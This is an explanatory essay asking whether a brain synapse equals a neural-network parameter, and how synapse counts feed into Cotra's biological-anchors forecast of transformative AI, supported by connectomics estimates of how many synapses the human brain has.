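# Does one brain synapse equal one neural network parameter?

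## What is being compared: synapses, parameters and bits

The human brain contains about 86 billion nerve cells, or neurons, which pass signals to one another at roughly 100 trillion junctions called synapses. An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, is a long series of calculations, with no cells or junctions. What it has learned is stored in its parameters (or weights), the numbers that training adjusts. Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Foundation Models*, put the largest current networks at about a trillion parameters.

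The early designers of neural networks gave parameters the role they thought synapses played in the brain. This parallel suggests comparing the number of synapses in a brain with the number of parameters in a network, and the simplest way to do so is to treat one synapse as equal to one parameter. Some forecasts of transformative AI (AI whose effect on the world would rival that of the industrial revolution) use the size of the brain as a guide to how many parameters a sufficiently capable model needs. Whether the one-to-one rule is useful for such forecasts depends a lot on what "equal" means.

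### Neurons and synapses

A typical neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive signals, and one long fibre called the axon that carries signals away. The axon splits at its far end into many terminals. A synapse usually joins a terminal of one neuron's axon to a dendrite of another, with a thin gap between them (Carlsmith, 2020, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*).

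A resting neuron maintains a voltage of about 60 to 70 millivolts across its outer membrane. Incoming signals push that voltage towards a threshold or away from it. If the voltage reaches the threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged particles flow in, and an electrical pulse called a spike runs down the axon. The spike lasts only milliseconds, and to a first approximation the neuron fires either a full spike or none.

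Signals normally cross the gap at a synapse chemically. An arriving spike lets calcium into the sending neuron's terminal, and the calcium can trigger the release of neurotransmitters, which drift across the gap and bind to the receiving neuron. This shifts the receiving neuron's voltage a little, making it more likely to fire if the synapse is excitatory and less likely if it is inhibitory. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, gives a rough split of 80% excitatory to 20% inhibitory.

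Some synapses shift the voltage more than others. Synaptic strength is how strongly a signal at one synapse affects the receiving neuron, and modellers often summarise it as a single number, the synaptic weight. Carlsmith defines this weight as the *expected* size of the effect. The actual effect varies from spike to spike at the same synapse, and is sometimes zero, because the release of the chemicals is partly a matter of chance.

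A synapse's strength also changes with use, which neuroscientists call synaptic plasticity. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that when one neuron repeatedly helps make another fire, the connection between them grows more effective. Most neuroscientists still think the brain stores what it learns largely through changes of this kind, which is why people compare synapses with parameters.

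### Units, parameters and training

The Nobel Prize's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), a popular account of the physics award to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton, describes the borrowing plainly: nodes stand in for neurons, and connections of adjustable strength stand in for synapses. "Unit" is another word for node. Each unit does one small calculation:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) = f(Σ wᵢxᵢ)

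| Symbol | In the network | In the brain |
|---|---|---|
| xᵢ | the number arriving from the i-th sending unit | how often the i-th sending neuron fires |
| wᵢ | the parameter on that connection | the strength of that synapse, negative if it is inhibitory |
| Σ wᵢxᵢ | the sum of the weighted inputs | the combined push on the receiving neuron's voltage |
| f | a fixed rule that turns the sum into an output | the relation between that push and the neuron's firing |
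| output | the number that goes on to other units | how often the receiving neuron fires |

For example, a unit might have inputs of 1, 0.5 and 2, with weights of 0.5, −1 and 0.25. The products are 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 0.5. A common choice of f replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the output is 0.5. If the second weight were −3, the sum would be −0.5, and the "inhibitory" second input would reduce the output to zero.

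A network feeds the outputs of some units to others, usually in layers. A forward pass is one run of the whole calculation, from input to answer. Training starts from random weights. The training program runs a forward pass on an example, measures how far the answer is from the right one, works out whether slightly increasing each weight would make the error larger or smaller, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Backpropagation is the standard method for finding these directions across many layers. If the right output in the example above were 0.7, raising the third weight from 0.25 to 0.35 would be enough, since its input is 2. Real training makes many small corrections to all the weights together.

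Nearly all of a neural network's parameters are connection weights. Hopfield's 1982 network had 30 units, and connecting every pair takes 435 connections, so it had fewer than 500 parameters. With 100 units it would have needed 4,950 connections. Most networks also have one parameter per unit that shifts its threshold, but a unit with thousands of inputs has thousands of weights. A parameter count is therefore better compared with the number of synapses than with the number of neurons.

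Tomaso Poggio, one of the founders of computational neuroscience, calls artificial neurons "caricatures of biological neurons" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*. In *Where is Memory Information Stored in the Brain?*, Tee and Taylor (2021) use the same weighted sum, with the synapse as the counterpart of wᵢ, but point out that a network's weights stay constant once training ends while synapses never stop changing. They conclude that the brain very probably doesn't work the way an artificial network does. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how the numbers compare, because two machines can work quite differently and still need about the same number of adjustable parts.

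A synapse acts only at its own location, while a parameter is a number in a computer's memory that a program can use in many places. This difference directly affects how their counts compare. Convolutional networks, which are designed for processing images, apply the same few parameters at every position in a picture. This is called weight sharing, and the brain has no obvious way to copy a strength from one synapse to thousands of others.

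### Bits, FLOP and orders of magnitude

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Two bits can distinguish four possibilities, and n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ, so a weight with 16 possible values takes 4 bits to store. The number of bits can be fractional. Something with about 26 distinguishable levels holds 4.7 bits, because 2^4.7 is about 26.

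A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication or an addition. The three-input unit above multiplies three times and adds each product to a running total, which makes six FLOP. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses the same count for a simple network, in which each parameter accounts for roughly one multiplication and one addition per forward pass. The number of FLOP measures how much computation a model does, which often rises with the number of parameters it has to learn and store, but doesn't have to.

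An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 100 trillion parameters (10¹⁴) is two orders of magnitude more than a trillion (10¹²). Half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3, and one and a half is a factor of about 30.

### Three senses of "equal"

People who say a synapse equals a parameter can mean at least three things, and they don't always notice which one they are defending.

People who equate a synapse with a parameter may mean that each is one adjustable quantity. This is the counting sense of the comparison. It is a claim about biology, and it would be false if learning could change two or three things at a synapse independently, or if many synapses carried no separately learned strength. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) criticizes forecasts on this ground, arguing that a parameter is a single number, while a real synapse and the neuron around it are much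 more than that.

Or they may mean that a synapse and a parameter store about the same number of bits, which is the storage sense. Olin-Ammentorp gives an estimate of 4.7 bits per synapse and compares it with artificial weights, which engineers once kept at 32 or 64 bits and can now compress to as few as 4. On those numbers the match is surprisingly close. But the 4.7 bits reflect only the shape of the dendritic spine, the small protrusion on which most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit, and leave out other properties, such as how likely the synapse is to release its chemicals. The estimate is also a capacity, the most that a synapse could hold by this measure, and the amount of information actually stored there through learning may be far less.

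The performance sense is the claim that a model needs about as many parameters as a brain has synapses to perform as well as the brain. Wright and colleagues reason this way in a "biology counting argument". They start from 10¹⁴ synapses and suggest that human-level intelligence may take far more than 10¹² parameters. They then go beyond one parameter per synapse because real neurons behave in more complex ways than artificial ones. They think 10¹⁵ parameters is a reasonable guess, and perhaps even 10¹⁸ or 10²¹. They also say they don't know whether future AI will need such large models.

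One of these claims can be true while another is false. In a toy example, a simple eye has 1,000 neurons behind it. Each neuron receives input from its own small patch of the scene through nine synapses and fires when that patch contains a vertical edge. Each synapse has one adjustable strength with 16 possible levels, so there are 9,000 synapses at 4 bits each.

An engineer now builds a network to do the same job, also with 4-bit weights. A synapse here is one adjustable quantity and holds exactly as many bits as a parameter, so the counting and storage claims are both true. But all 1,000 neurons look for the same thing. With weight sharing the engineer needs nine parameters, reused at each of the 1,000 patches, and the performance claim is wrong by a factor of 1,000. (The amount of computation hasn't shrunk at all. Nine weights at 1,000 places still cost about 18,000 FLOP per image.)

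If every neuron instead looks for a different pattern, and the patterns have nothing in common, no parameters can be shared and an ordinary network needs all 9,000. Synapses and parameters then match one for one in performance, but if the engineer's hardware handles only 16-bit numbers, storage differs by a factor of four. The counting claim can also fail while performance still matches. This happens if each synapse has a second adjustable property, such as how quickly it weakens when spikes arrive in rapid bursts, but the scene never changes fast enough for that property to matter. Each synapse then has two adjustable quantities, yet 9,000 parameters are still enough for the job.

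### Which sense a forecast needs

A forecaster estimating how large a model must be needs the performance sense. The other two senses provide evidence for it in different ways.

Counting synapses mostly helps to show that some number of parameters is enough. If one number captured everything that matters about a synapse, and the weighted sum captured everything that matters about a neuron, then a network with the brain's wiring and one parameter per synapse could in principle do what the brain does, given the right parameter values. It wouldn't follow that a smaller network must fail. Carlsmith makes the same point about computation, noting that the most efficient way to perform a task need not resemble the brain's way, and that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is necessary.

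Storage can also support the opposite argument, that if doing as well as a person takes a certain amount of learned information, a model needs at least enough parameters to hold it. But that minimum depends on how much stored information the task requires, which can't be determined from a capacity figure such as 4.7 bits per synapse alone.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* argues more directly that the brain's full number of synapses is necessary. It rejects a discount for models that use only a tenth of their connections, reasoning that if the brain could lose that many synapses without harm, it would already be built that way. Synapses use energy and space, so the argument has some force. But it supports only a claim about what cells can do with the learning rules available to them. The engineer with nine shared weights got below the biological number with a method that evolution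 didn't have.

The number of parameters a synapse is worth could depend on how the brain learns. *Parameter vs Synapse?*, a forum post that raises the question in relation to AI timelines, notes that some people think the brain has something better than backpropagation, while others think it has a clumsy approximation of it. A better learning rule would get more out of each synapse, so one synapse might be worth several parameters, while a worse rule would make it worth less than one.

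Hinton leans towards the second possibility. In an interview reported by Fortune (2023), he said that the brain has 100 trillion connections and the technology behind ChatGPT has between 500 billion and a trillion, yet GPT-4 knows "hundreds of times more" than any one person. He suggested that it may have a much better learning algorithm. Knowing many facts is only one kind of performance, and GPT-4 was trained on vastly more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so the comparison can't establish how many synapses one parameter is worth for everything a brain does. But it does make it hard to believe that the number of connections alone determines how much a system knows.

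A forecaster ends up with a ratio, the number of parameters per synapse. Multiplying it by the number of synapses gives the implied parameter count, which is the size a model would need if the ratio were right. For 100 trillion synapses, a ratio of one gives 100 trillion parameters. One parameter per hundred synapses gives a trillion, about the size of the largest networks in 2026, and ten parameters per synapse gives a quadrillion.

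## How a parameter count enters a forecast of transformative AI

The best-known forecast to use an implied parameter count is Ajeya Cotra's, from 2020, when she was a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She asked when a developer might first be able to afford the computation to train a transformative model. She estimated how many FLOP the training would take with 2020 methods, and then how quickly better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets would make it affordable. The parameter count affects only the estimate of training FLOP.

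She made six such estimates, which she called biological anchors because each starts from a quantity in nature. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, lists the weight she gave to each. Three "neural network" anchors, which share 65% of the weight, and a "genome" anchor, which has 10%, depend on the number of parameters. The other two start from a total amount of computation, either everything that nervous systems computed over the course of evolution (10%) or everything that one person's brain computes while growing up (5%). The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

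### From the brain's computation to 300 trillion parameters

For the neural network anchors, Cotra derives the parameter count from computation. She thinks computation is more fundamental because it allows comparisons between very different kinds of program.

The figure for the brain comes from Carlsmith, who wrote his report partly for this purpose. He counts "spikes through synapses", meaning each time a spike arrives at a synapse. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, that makes 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ events per second. At roughly 1 to 100 FLOP per event, this gives the range he finds plausible, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%.

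Cotra also uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per second as her central estimate for the brain. She raises it tenfold because she judges the network designs of 2020 to be less efficient than the brain's, which gives 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model that reads 3,000 to 4,000 words a second processes about 1,000 subjective seconds of text in each real second.

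To turn computation into parameters, she needs to know how much computation each parameter does. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass, and this ratio stays roughly constant as engineers make bigger networks of the same design. She then estimates that a model working at human speed needs 0.1 to 10 forward passes a second, and gives three reasons:

- If parameters are broadly like synapses, each should do its work about as often as a synapse receives a spike, which is 0.1 to 2 times a second.
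- People speak about 2.5 words a second and read about 4, so a model that handles one piece of text per forward pass would need a few passes a second to keep up.
- People take about 250 milliseconds to react, and fighter pilots and the best video game players take closer to 100. If each pass produces one action, matching them takes 4 to 10 passes a second.

Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, uses the middle of that range, 10¹⁵. Cotra chose a somewhat lower figure because she expected developers to look for designs that do more computation with each parameter, since models with fewer parameters need less training data. She shifted her whole distribution for FLOP per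 subjective second down by 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 30, to get a distribution of parameter counts centred on about 3 × 10¹⁴, or 300 trillion.

She did not set parameters equal to synapses. The analogy supports one of her two inputs, the number of forward passes a second, but the arguments from language and reaction time would also support a similar number. She notes that her central estimate of 300 trillion parameters is slightly below the number of synapses in the brain, but this depends on the synapse count used. Her range for that count runs up to 10¹⁵, and at a count of 100 trillion, her estimate gives three parameters per synapse.

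The synapse count was already in the calculation, so the closeness of the two numbers isn't independent evidence for the simple rule either. At the middle of each range, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second spread over 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses is about 3 FLOP per second per synapse. The tenfold increase for less efficient designs raises that to about 30. She then assigns about 30 FLOP per second to each parameter, which gives about one parameter per synapse. A hundredfold increase would have given about ten.

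That makes the increase for inefficiency quite important, and it is one of the weaker steps. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* passes on an objection from a commenter, David Schneider-Joseph, about how she compared human designs with nature's. Her reference points included dialysis machines against kidneys and solar panels against leaves. Most of them had little to do with the state of machine learning, and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or 20 years later. (The objection concerns an estimate of about 2.5 orders of magnitude, while the neural network anchors use one.)

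The ratio of computation to parameters is also only a pattern among existing networks, and Cotra gives two exceptions. GShard, a "mixture-of-experts" model, uses a small fraction of its parameters in each forward pass, while the chess computer Deep Blue did a lot of computation with few learned parameters. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), a study of how performance grows with model size when models learn by trial and error, suggests that for designs that differ this much, FLOP per forward pass may be a better measure of size than parameter count.

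### The genome anchor

The genome anchor uses the same 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second but sets the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 750 million. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes that build large brains, rather than through all possible large brains, and perhaps researchers could do something similar.

This is 400,000 times fewer parameters than the neural network anchors have. Each parameter would have to account for more than 10 million FLOP a second, compared with about 30 in those anchors. Cotra doubts that anyone could quickly design such a model. Doing so would require understanding how a genome specifies a brain, or finding another scheme that works as well. It also isn't clear that ordinary training methods could find good values for the parameters.

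She also offers a test based on mice, whose genome is about the same size as the human one. Suppose a model with a tenth of a mouse brain's computation could learn to learn new video games as well as a person does. She puts its computation at 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. If training takes one hour-long example for each of 750 million parameters, the total is

10¹¹ × 3,600 × 7.5 × 10⁸ = 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP,

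which she priced at $2.25 million. An ordinary network of that size would have cost about $200 million to train for the same job. Researchers had tried to build models that learn this way and had not succeeded by 2020, which she took as substantial evidence against the cheap route. It is evidence about the designs people had then, though, and doesn't show that a much smaller parameter count is impossible.

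### From parameters to training computation

All four of these anchors use the same formula:

Train FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

| Symbol | Meaning | Central value for the neural network anchors |
|---|---|---|
| F | FLOP per subjective second | 10¹⁶ |
| H | effective horizon length, in subjective seconds | 32 seconds, 8.8 hours or 1 year |
| P | number of parameters | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| α | how fast the need for data grows with P | about 0.8 |
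| K | a constant that sets the overall need for data | about 80 to 800 |

The effective horizon length is the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. For a model that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, it might be the length of the sentence. For a model learning to run a company, it could be years. F × H is the computation needed to process one stretch of data of that length, and K × P^α is the number of stretches that training requires. Doubling the parameters doubles the data required if α is 1, and raises it by about 74% if α is 0.8.

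Cotra treats α and K as uncertain and gives each a probability distribution, which she derives in Part 2 of her report. Her results in Part 3 give a way to check the central values. Dividing the median training FLOP by F × H leaves the number of stretches of data:

| Anchor | P | Typical H | Median training FLOP | Implied stretches of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, short horizon | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 3 × 10¹³ |
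| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 10¹⁴ |
| Neural network, long horizon | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 1 year | 10³⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Genome | 7.5 × 10⁸ | 5 years | 3 × 10³³ | 2 × 10⁹ |

She used the same scaling for all four, so comparing the genome row with each of the others gives an estimate of α. The three estimates run from about 0.75 to 0.93, with the spread coming partly from how heavily she rounded the medians. A value of 0.8 fits, and with it K comes out between about 80 and 800. (K cancels out in the comparisons below.)

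Horizon length matters far more than anything else in the table. Going from the short horizon to the long one multiplies training computation by about ten million, and Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out that her combined distribution over all the anchors spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. When she released the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the particular numbers were "very much in flux".

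### What a hundredfold error in the parameter count does

If the right parameter count is 100 times smaller than she assumed, 3 trillion instead of 300 trillion, the effect on training computation depends on whether F is smaller too.

If the brain needs all its synapses to process signals but few of them hold a separately learned value, F stays the same and training computation falls by a factor of 100^α, or about 40 when α is 0.8. The engineer with nine shared weights was in this position.

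But if most synapses contribute nothing that a model must reproduce, the model can omit their computation as well as their parameters. F and P then both fall 100-fold, and training computation falls by a factor of 100^(1+α), or about 4,000.

These results are sensitive to α, which is hard to measure. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* covers models trained on video games and on a toy task with handwritten digits. The best model size grew as training compute raised to a power between about 0.4 and 0.8. In Cotra's formula that power is 1/(1+α) when F rises in proportion to P, so the measurements correspond to an α of about 0.25 to 1.5. If α is 0.25, a hundredfold cut in P reduces training compute by a factor of only about 3 with F fixed, or about 300 if F falls in proportion. If α is 1.5, the factors are 1,000 and 100,000. The paper warns against taking its measured exponents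 literally and says that careful measurement might give 0.5 in every domain, which would make α equal to 1 and the factors 100 and 10,000.

The same study found that models of the same size can need very different amounts of training for different tasks. To use computation efficiently, a model playing the game Dota 2 had to train about 2,000 times longer than an equally large model trained on the handwritten digits. With F fixed, an error that large in the amount of training would change the forecast more than a hundredfold error in the parameter count.

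### Converting the error into years

To convert a change in the computation required for training into years, a forecaster needs the growth rate of effective compute, which is the computation available for training multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, cutting the requirement by a factor of s brings the forecast date forward by log s / log g years.

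In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander writes that Cotra expected growth of 3.6-fold a year and that actual growth was 10.7-fold. There is some doubt about the 3.6 figure, because the article also gives it as the measured growth in physical computation alone. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra assumed that after 2025 algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and spending would double every two years. Together, these assumptions imply growth of only about 2.5-fold a year.

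The lower figure also fits her conclusion better. Alexander describes the gap between the AI of 2020 and transformative AI as about twelve orders of magnitude. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would close that gap in 30 years, by 2050, the median she chose. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close it in 22 years, by the early 2040s. The match with her median is only rough, since she expected faster growth up to 2025. The table gives all three rates, with α at 0.8.

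| Reduction in parameters | Training computation falls by | Years earlier at 2.5-fold growth | At 3.6-fold | At 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold, F fixed | 6 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 10-fold, F falls too | 63 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 100-fold, F fixed | 40 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 100-fold, F falls too | 4,000 | 9.0 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

If the true parameter count is higher than Cotra assumed, the same numbers apply as delays. They are all based on steady growth, but she expected growth to slow eventually, as spending on a training run reached a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output and prices levelled off after falling by six orders of magnitude. A delay that extended into that slower period would last longer than the table shows.

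### What went wrong with the 2050 forecast

By 2022, Cotra had moved her median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). When Alexander wrote his retrospective, most of the forecasts he thought worth discussing ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

He blames the miss mainly on underestimating algorithmic progress. His evidence is a 2025 analysis by John Crox, which compared Cotra's forecast and Tom Davidson's 2023 update of her model with measurements from 2020 to 2025. Both forecasts were close on spending and the price of computation. But they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the measured rate was about 200%, a tripling. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

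Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mostly on one study by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much less computation it took each year to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Astral Codex Ten notes that later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and that matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had acknowledged that she spent less time on this rate than on any of the other three main parts of her model.

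A reader commenting at Astral Codex Ten disputed that one input explains the miss. The reader objected that when Cotra shortened her own timeline in 2022, she listed about five changes, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. So a reasonable version of her model could have given an earlier date in other ways. Alexander thinks she had little freedom in choosing the rate of algorithmic progress, because the Hernandez and Brown study was the only one of its kind available to her. He also thinks nearly everything else in the model was more or less right.

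Alexander argues that the brain anchors made little difference to the forecast. The highest and lowest roughly cancel, and keeping only the human brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days means the estimates "barely change". This is good evidence that the strange anchors, such as the one for all of evolution, didn't distort the result. It is weaker evidence about the role of synapses, because the anchor he keeps still includes the same 300 trillion parameters.

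By the formula, twelve orders of magnitude take about 12 years at 10.7-fold growth instead of 30 at 2.5-fold growth, so getting the growth rate wrong accounts for about 18 years. At 2.5-fold growth, a mistake about parameters would move the date that far only if the model needed about 12,000 times fewer of them, even with F falling in step. With F fixed, it would have to need more than a billion times fewer, which would leave a few hundred thousand parameters. Nobody in the debate over synapses proposes that, so Alexander's conclusion also holds for the parameter count, and a plausible error about synapses can't explain why the forecast was so late.

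The synapse question may still matter for a forecast made now. Six years of 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute cover about six of the twelve orders of magnitude. A hundredfold cut in both P and F removes 3.6 orders, which is less than a third of the original distance but more than half of what would be left. At that growth rate, the cut moves the date by only three and a half years. A threefold disagreement about parameters per synapse, which is the gap between Cotra's central estimate and the simple rule applied to 100 trillion synapses, moves it by less than a year.

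## How many synapses there are, and how many carry a separately learned weight

Whether Cotra's 300 trillion parameters amount to three per synapse or to fewer than one depends on a total that nobody has counted directly. Synapses are 200 to 500 nanometres across, so only an electron microscope can show them, and they start to decay soon after death, as a source quoted by Carlsmith explains. Researchers count them in small pieces of tissue and scale up, either by volume or by number of neurons:

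total synapses = synapses per cubic millimetre × cubic millimetres of tissue

total synapses = synapses per neuron × number of neurons

Both methods rely on an average, and the right average differs greatly from one part of the brain to another.

### Where the range of 100 trillion to a quadrillion comes from

The best-studied region is the neocortex, the folded outer part of the human brain, which makes up about 80% of its volume. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* (2015), a short review of published counts, cites 20 billion neurons there with an average of 7,000 synapses each, which makes 140 trillion synapses. Textbook figures for the cerebral cortex range from 60 trillion to 240 trillion.

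The number of synapses is uncertain partly because the number of neurons is uncertain. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports averages of about 19 billion neocortical neurons in women and 23 billion in men among 94 Danish adults. Individual counts ranged from 14.7 to 32 billion, which would mean about 100 to 220 trillion synapses at 7,000 per neuron. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives only 12 to 16 billion cortical neurons, which would mean 84 to 112 trillion synapses at the same ratio.

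AI Impacts had to guess the number of synapses in the whole brain because it knew of no convincing measurements of synapse density outside the cortex. If the number of synapses is proportional to volume, the whole brain has about 1.3 times as many as the neocortex. If it is proportional to energy use, of which the neocortex accounts for 44%, the whole brain has 2.3 times as many. These two assumptions give a range of 180 to 320 trillion synapses.

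The cerebellum holds most of the brain's neurons but probably adds little to its synapse count. Nearly all of these neurons are granule cells, which receive only a few synapses each. The cerebellum's Purkinje cells receive up to 200,000 each but are far rarer. If 60 billion granule cells received five synapses each and 20 million Purkinje cells received the full 200,000, the total would be about 4 trillion, or a few per cent of the brain's synapses.

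The figure of a quadrillion (10¹⁵) has much weaker support. Carlsmith bases his range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ on a neuroscience textbook, a video in which the neuroscientist Henry Markram uses 10¹⁵, and AI Impacts, whose range stops at 320 trillion (3.2 × 10¹⁴). The textbook multiplies 100 billion neurons by an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. An average of 10,000 is hard to believe because most neurons are granule cells, which have far fewer synapses than that.

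AI Impacts found the same range on Human-memory.net, which gave no citation or explanation. It also found an estimate of 700 trillion synapses in a Wikipedia article, which assumed that all 100 billion neurons have 7,000 synapses each. This was apparently a mistake, because the original source gives that average only for the neocortex.

The synapse counts behind older estimates of the brain's computing power varied even more. Among the estimates Carlsmith lists, Robert Freitas's from 1996 implies 10 trillion synapses, while Carver Mead's from 1990 assumes 10 quadrillion, a thousand times as many.

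### Scaling up from one cubic millimetre

*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) describes a map of every synapse in a piece of human brain. Surgeons had removed the piece from a 45-year-old woman's temporal lobe to reach the source of her epilepsy. The team cut it into 5,019 slices and imaged each one with an electron microscope.

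Software found 149.9 million synapses in about one cubic millimetre of brain tissue. Checks by hand showed that it had missed 11% of the excitatory synapses and 35% of the inhibitory ones, but had also counted some that did not exist, so the corrected total was only slightly higher, at 152.8 million. The sample contained 57,180 cells, but only 16,087 were neurons. The rest were mostly glia, which support neurons, and blood vessel cells.

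The same sample gives very different totals for the whole brain, depending on how one scales it up:

| Method | Calculation | Synapses in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| By volume | 150 million × 1 million | 150 trillion |
| By all cells, mistaken for neurons | 2,600 per cell × 86 billion | 230 trillion |
| By neurons | 9,300 per neuron × 86 billion | 800 trillion |

Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped* describes the sample as one-millionth of a brain, and the first row uses that figure. This calculation treats the cerebellum, the brainstem and all the wiring between regions as if they were temporal cortex. The second row is based on an easy mistake with the headline figures, and its result falls within AI Impacts' range by coincidence. The last row assumes that every granule cell has as many synapses as a cortical neuron, and the textbook has the same problem.

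Scaling the sample only to the neocortex is fairer. At 9,300 synapses per neuron, the neocortex's 12 to 23 billion neurons would have 110 to 210 trillion synapses, a range that includes the usual estimate of 140 trillion. But 9,300 may be somewhat high, because the sample had about a third fewer neurons per cubic millimetre than earlier studies had found in human temporal cortex. At the earlier density, the same number of synapses would come to about 6,000 per neuron. The team also couldn't rule out that epilepsy, or the drugs used to treat it, had subtly changed the tissue.

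The synapse density of the human sample is harder to reconcile with measurements from animals. *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics* puts the density in mouse cortex at about a billion synapses per cubic millimetre. *Multi-scale account of the network structure of macaque visual cortex* gives 630 million for rats. It also gives 830 million for macaques, which is the average of two studies that differ by more than a factor of two. The density in the human sample is less than a fifth of the macaque figure.

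Some of this gap comes from the white matter in the sample, which is mostly long-distance wiring and has few synapses. A difference between species seems unlikely to explain the rest, at least among primates, because Sherwood, Miller and colleagues (2020) found in *Invariant Synapse Density and Neuronal Connectivity Scaling in Primate Neocortical Evolution* that density is about the same across primate species. At the macaque density, 140 trillion synapses would fit into about a sixth of the volume that AI Impacts gives for the human neocortex. The true total could therefore be a few times higher than 140 trillion, and AI Impacts' upper figure of 320 trillion for the whole brain shouldn't be dismissed.

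### Mice, monkeys and children

Synapses per neuron also vary between species, with unexpectedly fewer in the primary visual cortex of macaques than in that of mice. Gregg Wildenberg and colleagues compared similar neurons from this region, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. They found nearly 6,000 synapses on 107 macaque neurons and over 9,700 on 81 mouse neurons. They concluded that the macaque neurons receive two to five times fewer synapses, according to the University of Chicago's *UChicago, Argonne study finds mouse neurons have two to five times more synapses*.

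To look for a cause, the team trained artificial networks with a penalty on signals and connections, since both use energy in a brain. Larger networks ended up with sparser connections. The macaque brain still has more synapses in total because it has many more neurons.

The finding doesn't hold for the whole cortex. *The meso-connectomes of mouse, marmoset, and macaque* reports that neurons in the macaque's prefrontal cortex have more spines than mouse neurons do. Mouse neurons are much the same in both areas. A per-neuron figure from one area of one species is therefore a poor guide to a human average. The finding also counts against using connections per neuron as a measure of ability.

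The total also changes with age. In mice it starts close to zero. *Isochronic development of cortical synapses in primates and mice* reports that two visual cortex neurons from six-day-old mice had no excitatory synapses on the spines of the dendrites examined. In people, the number peaks in childhood and then falls. A Wikipedia passage that AI Impacts quotes gives about a quadrillion synapses for a three-year-old and 100 to 500 trillion for an adult, which would be a loss of between half and nine-tenths. The loss is well established, but these second-hand numbers are only a rough guide to its size. The decline in old age is smaller. *The times they are a-changin’* cites about 20% fewer synaptic terminals in the frontal cortex of people over 60.

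Forecasts of how large a finished model must be should use the adult synapse count, since adults have all the abilities being forecast. The childhood peak would matter if a model also needed spare connections during training that could be discarded afterwards.

About 200 trillion synapses is a better central estimate for an adult brain than 100 trillion, and anything from 100 to 300 trillion is plausible.

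### Several synapses between the same two cells

A raw count still overstates the number of separate weights if some synapses duplicate one another. The simplest case is an axon that forms two synapses on the same neuron. In the weighted sum, both carry the same input x, so their effects add up to w₁x + w₂x = (w₁ + w₂)x. Two synapses with strengths of 0.2 and 0.3 do the work of one parameter set to 0.5. (This assumes that it makes no difference where on the dendrites they sit.)

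In the human sample, Shapson-Coe and colleagues found that 96.5% of connections consisted of one synapse, 3% of two and under half a per cent of three or more, an average of about 1.04 synapses per connection. But the software often broke one axon into several pieces, which makes connections with several synapses look rarer than they are. When the team corrected one axon by hand, only 72% of its 397 partners received a single synapse from it. Another 16% received two, 7% three and 2% four, while one neuron received 53, for an average of at least 1.6 synapses per partner.

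The team chose that axon because it already appeared to form an unusually strong connection, so it probably isn't typical. On this evidence, duplicate synapses reduce the number of separate weights by a factor of between 1.04 and 1.6. The factor would be at the lower end if duplicate synapses on different dendrites had different effects.

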